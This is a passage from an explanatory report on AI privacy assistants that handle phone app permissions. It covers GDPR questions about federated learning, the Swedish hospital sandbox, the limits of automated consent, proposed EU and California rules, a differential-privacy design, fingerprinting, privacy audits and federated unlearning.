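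For the same reason, an assistant's provider that sends coded permission logs to an analytics company would have to tell its users that it does so. The analytics company might also be able to identify some users from their lists of apps.

### Are model updates and trained models personal data?

The *TechDispatch* warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, because someone might be able to extract information about a person in the training data from what the devices exchange. It describes full reconstruction as difficult and often impossible, so it says the provider should assess this risk case by case before the system starts. The *TechDispatch* is guidance on a technology and does not state the Supervisor's official policy.

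An individual update from a permission model is probably personal data. It comes from a known device and can reveal how often its user allows requests, or even the user's privacy profile. After secure aggregation, a sum of updates from several hundred people is much easier to defend as anonymous, provided the server cannot isolate any one of them. The operator of a second server that holds only random shares could also argue, after *EDPS v SRB*, that the shares are not personal data for that operator. The argument would fail if the operator could reasonably obtain the other shares.

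The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 sets the test for whether a finished model is anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. The assessment covers all means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Supervisory authorities check the assessment against the provider's documentation, so a provider needs records of how it trained the model and which attacks it tested.

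Differential privacy can supply some of this evidence. A small epsilon for each user's whole contribution is a strong argument for anonymity, but the EDPB has set no numerical threshold, so no value guarantees that an authority will agree. A model fine-tuned on Ana's phone is designed to describe her, so a provider that stores a readable backup of it holds personal data.

If the shared model is anonymous, the GDPR does not govern its distribution, though training it still required a legal basis. If the model is not anonymous, sending it to other phones discloses participants' personal data to strangers.

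### The Swedish hospital case

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a model together to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each would train it on its own patients' data and share only what the model had learned. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, advised them in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the regulator helps a project interpret the law. The project used no real personal data, according to IMY's presentation of the results, *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023).

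IMY's *English Summary* (2023) reports that the local training appeared to have a legal basis, but that combining the results would disclose patient data. Each provider could have learned about the other's patients through membership inference or model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data from a model. IMY called this possible, "albeit cumbersome". Swedish law generally requires patient data to be kept secret, and IMY did not examine whether an exception applied. The providers therefore had no confirmed legal way to use the method on real patients. IMY limited its conclusion to this project.

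In *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health data*, Brännvall, Linge and Östman tested differential privacy and homomorphic encryption on standard models. Of the two, only differential privacy limits what one hospital could learn from the finished model.

IMY's later documents contain a more developed test but no clear change of position. In its February 2025 guidance, IMY says that personal data may remain in a model and warns that people's rights can be hard to respect there. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, IMY's 2026 report on AI suppliers refers to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 for models trained on personal data. In 2023, a cumbersome attack was enough for IMY to find a disclosure, whereas the EDPB's test considers whether anyone is reasonably likely to carry out the attack. In a case like the hospitals', a provider with good evidence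 that attacks fail might now get a different answer.

### Why the assistant can refuse but not consent

Suppose the taxi app relies on Ana's consent to use her location, and her assistant predicts that she would agree. If the assistant taps "allow" by itself, the app gets her location, but Ana has not consented, because she has taken no affirmative action and may not know that the app asked. Morel and Fischer-Hübner therefore consider the lawfulness of fully automated consent "highly questionable", however accurate the prediction.

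Switching the assistant on could reasonably count as Ana's consent to a narrow instruction, such as letting one named taxi app use her location to find a driver. It cannot count as consent to a general instruction, because Ana cannot be informed about companies and purposes she has not yet encountered. Another proposal, from interviews by Colnago and colleagues, is to delay sharing the data so that the user has time to object. Morel and Fischer-Hübner reject this too, because silence is not an affirmative action.

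Refusing consent needs no such action. The GDPR explicitly allows people to object to certain processing "by automated means using technical specifications", and Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that software may also refuse or withdraw consent. The browser extension *I don't care about cookies* accepts cookies on the user's behalf, which does not produce valid consent. Consent-O-Matic, another browser tool, leaves banners it can't handle on the screen for the user to decide.

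| What the assistant does without asking | Does it work legally? |
|---|---|
| Denies a permission | Yes |
| Withdraws consent or objects to processing | Yes |
| Recommends "allow" and waits for the user | Yes, if the app has given the user enough information |
| Grants a permission that the app needs to fulfil a contract | Possibly, because the app does not rely on consent |
| Grants a permission where the app relies on consent | No, the app gets the data without valid consent |

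Users should also have to switch on automatic decisions themselves. Morel and Fischer-Hübner connect this to Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

The legal risk of an automated "allow" falls mainly on the app's developer, who must be able to prove consent but can't tell whether Ana or her assistant tapped the button. An operating system could solve this by marking automatic answers, so that developers who need consent know they must still ask her.

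These rules are less inconvenient than they seem. Software may automate denials, and an early version of Liu and colleagues' assistant recommended only those. The assistant can collect its "allow" recommendations and show them, with the purpose of each request, when the user installs an app. One informed answer can then cover later requests for the same purpose. The user still has to read the list, and the quality of their consent is doubtful if they accept every recommendation without looking.

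### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital legislation. None of the changes discussed here was law by early December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after that, so the two sides will miss the end-of-2026 deadline EU leaders had requested.

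The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person, but the Council rejected this. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council would keep the existing definition, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, calls the Council's definition "relative". These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a Council paper describes a new Article 29a that would leave the definition alone but move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the preamble into the law itself. The EDPB would then have to set out when coding prevents others from identifying people.

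Neither version would help a provider that stores decisions under user accounts, because the provider can identify its users itself. The narrower definition would mainly have benefited recipients such as analytics companies and the operators of second servers.

The Commission's proposal on machine-readable choices mattered more for privacy assistants. It would have required websites and apps to accept automated signals that give or refuse consent, and browsers to let users set them (McDermott, *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*). An assistant could then have sent one signal instead of answering every banner. A signal that Ana had set herself would have been much closer to real consent than a prediction of what she might choose.

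The Council removed this duty, but Parliament could restore it. PPC Land (2026) reports intense industry lobbying, with Google playing a central role, and Rudl notes that Germany and France had opposed the plan for fear of harming European businesses. Under the Council's text, websites could set cookies for six purposes without consent, and would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. A website could still ask the same person three times a year, so a tool that refuses automatically would remain useful.

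According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council also wants the GDPR to state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. This could give a provider of federated learning a firmer legal basis under the GDPR, but it would not by itself remove the separate ePrivacy rule on reading information from Ana's phone.

### Opt-out signals in California

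California already requires businesses covered by its privacy law to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells each website that the user does not want it to sell their data or share them for targeted advertising. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored such signals. From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browsers to offer a setting for the signal.

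The signal has legal force in California because the law there lets many businesses sell data until the user objects. In the EU, by contrast, a website that needs consent cannot infer it from the absence of a signal.

The opt-out signal only partly helps a permission assistant, because the new duty applies to browsers and not to phone operating systems, and opting out of sales does not stop an app from collecting data. Ana may want the taxi app to have her location but not sell it, so her assistant would have to handle the permission and the opt-out separately. It could send the opt-out automatically, but California's regulations require the tool that sends the signal to make the signal's effect clear to users.

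## How could the protections be combined in one assistant?

A permission assistant can combine the protections by making its decisions on the phone and choosing a separate method for each kind of data that has to leave the phone. Morel and colleagues recommend such combinations, for instance federated learning with differential privacy. The design below is an illustration, and its numbers come from calculations rather than a working system.

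### An assistant for 100,000 users

Suppose that 50,000 of the assistant's 100,000 users agree to help improve it.

| Stage | What leaves the phone | Who could see it | Protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter profiles | Nothing | Nobody | The phone downloads all profiles and picks one | Traces of the volunteers' decisions in the profiles |
| Everyday decisions | "Allow" or "deny" | The requesting app | Local processing | What the app can infer from the answer |
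| Shared training | One update a year | The server sees a sum over 2,000 phones | Secure aggregation and differential privacy | The fact that the phone took part |
| Hard cases | A short description, if the user agrees | An approved program | Trusted hardware | Flaws in the program, side channels, physical attacks |
| App ratings | One encrypted lookup a night | The server sees that a lookup took place | Private information retrieval | Almost nothing, if every phone follows the schedule |
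| Accuracy reports | One yes-or-no answer a year | The server sees a noisy total | Secure aggregation and differential privacy | The fact that the phone took part |
| Deletion | A request to delete | The provider | Regular retraining | The user's influence on models already released |

To build the starter profiles, the provider pays 500 volunteers to record their decisions, and it publishes only profiles based on at least 20 volunteers.

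Shared training is the most complicated stage. Each year, 40,000 of the willing phones take part in one of 20 rounds, which makes 2,000 phones per round. The model has only about 100 weights. Each phone trains it on the user's decisions, clips the update to a length of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 to every weight. If at least 1,500 of the 2,000 phones are honest and stay connected, their combined noise has a standard deviation of

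$$0.11 \times \sqrt{1500} \approx 4.3$$

This gives each user a privacy budget of about $\varepsilon = 1$ for the year, with a $\delta$ of one in a million. If all 2,000 phones report, the noise in the average update has a length of about 0.025, which should leave plenty of signal to learn from. With 10,000 weights, the noise would be ten times as long.

The guarantee depends on the other participants being real, because the noise one phone adds hides little of an update with a length of 1. So the design needs a registry of phones that the provider cannot fill with fake users, preferably one that an outside organisation runs.

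The other 10,000 willing phones send accuracy reports instead, so nobody uses two privacy budgets in the same year. Suppose the provider wants to count the strict users whom the assistant serves badly. Each phone sends "yes" only if its user has a strict profile and often overrules the assistant. If every phone randomised its answer with $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise would shift the estimated total by about 96 people, which could hide a small group. If each phone instead adds a small part of the noise and secure aggregation sums the answers, the error falls to between one and two people.

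In hard cases, the assistant asks its user, Ana. She can also choose to send a description of the request to a larger model on trusted hardware, for instance when an AI agent asks for something that no ordinary permission covers. If one compromised server can read one request in 1,000 and she sends 100 a year, the chance that it reads at least one that year is about 10%.

Every phone downloads a table of ratings for the 5,000 most popular apps and uses private lookup for the rest, on a fixed schedule of one lookup each night. If Ana installs three rare apps on the same day, the last rating arrives on the third night, and until then the assistant asks her about that app.

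### Three designs compared

The middle design in this table is the design described above without the larger model. Of the other two, one keeps everything on the phone and the other sends every request to trusted hardware.

| Adversary | Local only | Local decisions with protected training | Central processing in trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious provider | Learns nothing about ordinary users' decisions | Sees noisy totals and who took part | Sees when encrypted requests arrive and how long they are |
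| Malicious or hacked server | Could send out a harmful software update | Could also use fake users to isolate one person's update | Needs a flaw, a side channel or physical access, but could then read whole requests |
| Other participants | Can look for traces of the volunteers' decisions | Can also probe the shared model, within the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets | Can probe any model trained on users' data, so the risk depends on the noise |
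| Requesting app | Sees the answer | Sees the answer | Sees the answer |
| Someone with the phone | Can read the decision history and personal model | Can read the same data | Finds less data, but can question the assistant if the phone is unlocked |

The local design is the better choice for a small developer, because there is no server of stored decisions to secure and protected training works badly with few people. With 1,000 willing users and 20 rounds, each round would have only 50 phones. The same privacy budget would then require noise with a length of 0.86, almost as long as the largest possible average update.

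The middle design suits a phone maker, which has enough users and can build the assistant into the operating system. It is worth the effort if people's choices or the available apps change too fast for new volunteers to cover. A phone maker can add trusted hardware for requests that need a large language model, but sending every permission request to that hardware would expose far more data for little benefit.

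A user with strong reasons to distrust the provider should choose the local design, turn off remote features and prefer software that outsiders have inspected. She should also be able to delay updates until someone has checked them. None of the three designs helps if she distrusts the maker of the operating system.

### What an app learns from an answer

The requesting app has to receive an answer, and it can draw conclusions from it. Suppose that 5% of users have a strict profile and refuse 90% of camera requests, while everyone else refuses 5%. If Ana's assistant refuses, the probability that she has the strict profile is

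$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.49$$

One refusal raises the app's estimate from 5% to 49%. A second refusal, for a different permission with the same rates, could raise it to about 95%.

Answers that depend on the situation can reveal more. If the assistant normally gives a weather app Ana's location but refuses whenever she is at a clinic, a sudden refusal suggests that she is somewhere sensitive. The assistant can avoid this leak by ignoring location when it decides, which makes its predictions only slightly less accurate. Delays can also reveal information. An instant answer probably comes from the software, while an answer after four seconds suggests that the assistant had to ask Ana because its prediction was uncertain. Instead of openly refusing, the phone could return empty or fake data, as the Berkeley system sometimes did, but an app may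 detect implausible data.

### When unusual choices identify a user

A set of privacy choices can also make someone recognisable, as browser makers learned from the Do Not Track signal. Trackers can recognise a browser by its combination of settings, a technique called fingerprinting. In 2019, Apple removed the signal from Safari to prevent its "potential use as a fingerprinting variable", according to release notes quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Removes Useless 'Do Not Track' Feature From Latest Beta Versions* (2019). WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, says that trackers did use the signal this way and that it made people who had switched it on more distinctive.

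A signal reveals less about each user when more people send it. If 5% of users send it, a tracker can rule out the other 95%, but if half send it, the tracker can rule out only half. California's requirement that browsers offer Global Privacy Control, a single yes-or-no signal, should therefore make that signal less revealing. *Advanced Data Protection Control*, a European proposal, lets users state more detailed preferences, which *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) warns could help trackers identify people across websites. Twelve independent yes-or-no preferences have 4,096 possible combinations. Among 100,000 users, that is an average of 24 people per combination, and the rarest combinations may have only one.

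The best measurements come from ad blockers, whose users can choose among dozens of filter lists. In *Double-Edged Shield*, El Hajj Chehade, Stock and Troncoso collected 18,494 configurations that AdGuard users had posted on a forum. They designed web pages containing elements that only certain lists block. A website could work out most of a visitor's lists from which elements loaded, without running a dedicated tracking script. Half of the users shared their fingerprint with fewer than 48 people. Those who had changed only a few lists mostly remained in groups of at least 128, unless they had picked a rare combination. People who had customised heavily to block more trackers were the easiest to recognise. The forum attracts people who block aggressively, so the figures may not describe ordinary users.

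Nobody seems to have measured this risk for permission decisions, and it is probably smaller for a single app. Every website can test the same ad-blocker settings, but an app receives only the answers to its own requests. If it requests six permissions, there are at most 64 possible patterns of answers. An advertising company with code in ten such apps could collect 60 answers from one phone, which might be enough to recognise the phone after its owner resets the advertising identifier. The assistant can reduce this risk by giving the profile's usual answer whenever its prediction is nearly even between allowing and denying. Ana's answers would then match those of thousands of other people more often, although a few would suit her slightly less.

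AI agents increase the number of companies that may receive a user's privacy choices. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a trip booking in which the user's agent passes their name and dates to a travel agent, which passes them to a hotel agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first agent. A browser can attach a privacy signal to everything it sends, but a chain of agents has no single point where this can be done, so the researchers built prototypes that pass preferences along the chain. An assistant using this approach should send only the instruction for the current task, such as "do not reuse these dates for advertising", and keep the full profile on the phone.

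### How to check the assistant

A provider should first write down its threat model. For the illustration, this would list the five adversaries, what each can observe, and assumptions such as "at least 1,500 phones per round are honest". It should also list what the design does not prevent, including inferences from answers. Without these statements, outsiders can't tell whether a successful attack is one the provider promised to prevent.

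The provider can then attack its own model before releasing it. One test is to try to reconstruct a test user's decisions from a single update. Another is membership inference, which can also check the claimed privacy budget. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) is a software framework that runs such attacks and converts the results into a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. The basic calculation is

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{share of members found} - \delta}{\text{share of non-members wrongly flagged}}$$

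Suppose the provider loads several hundred test phones with invented decisions and picks by coin toss which of them join the training. If an attack correctly identifies 30% of the phones that joined and wrongly flags 5% of those that did not, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. A claim of $\varepsilon = 1$ would then be false, provided there were enough test phones to rule out chance. If the attack identified only 10% of the phones that joined, the result would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it.

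Researchers at Meta published an audit of this kind, *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026), in September 2026. They tested a method similar to Apple's noisy votes on artificial emails, with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 1.695. They replaced 64 of the 8,192 artificial texts with ones designed to reveal whether a test user had taken part, then ran a million simulated trials with the test user in the pool of possible participants and a million without. The table shows the highest lower limit on $\varepsilon$ for each type of attack.

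| Texts sent to the devices | Restaurant and shop reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list, nothing replaced | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Best attack with natural text | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Best attack with random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

For realistic text, the attacks achieved at most 40% of the leakage that the guarantee permits. Test users whose texts were random strings were much easier to detect, so an audit of only typical users can miss most of the risk to unusual ones. The simulation used public datasets and 100 participants per round, and does not show how a deployed service would perform. Aketi and colleagues also consider the many trials too resource-intensive for routine use in production.

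An audit needs less computation if it adds many test records to one training run instead of repeating the training. In *Let's Ask Gauss* by Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), the auditor observes the noisy gradient at every step and measures how strongly it points in the direction of each test record. The scores form one bell curve for records used in training and another for records left out, and the distance between the curves gives the lower limit on $\varepsilon$. For an image model with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 8, this method gave a lower limit of 6.7, while two earlier one-run methods gave only 4.7 and 3.3. Strict guarantees are much harder to check. At $\varepsilon = 1$, every one-run audit in *Detectability without Interference* (2026) gave a lower limit close to zero, and the results varied widely between runs. For the illustrated assistant, a one-run audit could expose a serious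 mistake but could hardly confirm the privacy budget.

Inspecting the code can find mistakes that such audits miss. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran differential privacy software on two datasets that differed by one person, using identical random numbers. They replayed the noisy results of the first run in the second, so any remaining difference outside the protected calculations was a leak. They found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. One program removed extreme values from the data but then used the original data, and another used its privacy budget twice but counted it once. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, used the exact size of the dataset, which can reveal whether someone is in it if the dataset is small. The researchers found no violations in the parts they tested of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy,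 PipelineDP and Google's library, though these may still contain errors. They recommend using established libraries rather than writing new code.

Outsiders could test the assistant's own software in a similar way by setting up two phones with the same apps and random numbers but opposite decisions, then comparing everything the phones send to the provider. In the local design, the messages should be identical. In the middle design, only the training update and the accuracy report should differ, and both should stay within the clipping limit. For this test, the provider must publish the client code and let others confirm that it produces the program users install. This is especially important in the middle design because the phone itself adds the noise and checks the list of participants.

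### Deleting a user's data

Ana can erase her local history, counters and personal model from the phone. If the provider stores an encrypted backup, destroying every copy of the key makes the backup unreadable. Removing her influence from a shared model is harder, because training has mixed her decisions with everyone else's.

The reliable method is to retrain the model from the beginning without her data. Federated unlearning aims for a similar result with less work. Some methods use old updates to estimate how training would have gone without her. One of these, FedEraser, requires participants to store their updates regularly, according to *BadFU* (2025). *BadFU* also shows that a malicious participant can use deletion requests to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger.

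Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, tested how much such methods remove. Ten participants trained an image classifier, and one asked to leave. The researchers focused on the images from this participant that the model had memorised most strongly, which it classified correctly mainly because it had trained on them. After full retraining, the model got 23% of these right. After six existing methods, it still got 47% to 61% right, including 55% with NoT, a method from 2025. The researchers' own method resets weights that seem to store memorised details and then trains the model a little further. This took roughly half as long as retraining and lowered the score to 31%, which is closer to real deletion but still leaves some traces.

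The retrained model also classified 81% of all the departed participant's images correctly, because it had learned the same patterns from other people's images. Deletion in this sense removes only what a model learned from one person alone, so a permission model can still predict that Ana refuses to share her location with games after her data is deleted.

Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, reduce the work of retraining by using only some of the remaining participants. In a simulation with 64 participants, the server picked 25 whose past updates had supported the shared model but differed from those of the person leaving. Including the original training, this required about 69% less communication and 57% to 61% less computation than full retraining. When participants' data differed greatly, accuracy on the remaining participants' data was 49%, compared with 55%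 for full retraining, on a task with 100 kinds of image, but on an easier task with ten kinds the best version slightly outperformed full retraining. To choose the 25, the server has to keep a summary of every participant's past updates. Secure aggregation is meant to hide those updates, so the method would need changes to fit the middle design.

The example assistant hardly needs these methods because its model is small. A full retraining requires only one short message from each participating phone, plus the overhead of secure aggregation. But retraining after every deletion request would use up the privacy budgets of the people who stay. If the same phones took part in retraining every month, their yearly $\varepsilon$ would rise from 1 to nearly 4. A better compromise is to retrain once a year, starting again from the volunteers' model and leaving out everyone who has withdrawn.

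Until then, differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about Ana from the old model. The provider should tell her that this small influence remains until the next training. It should also give old versions of the model an expiry date so that phones do not keep using them.
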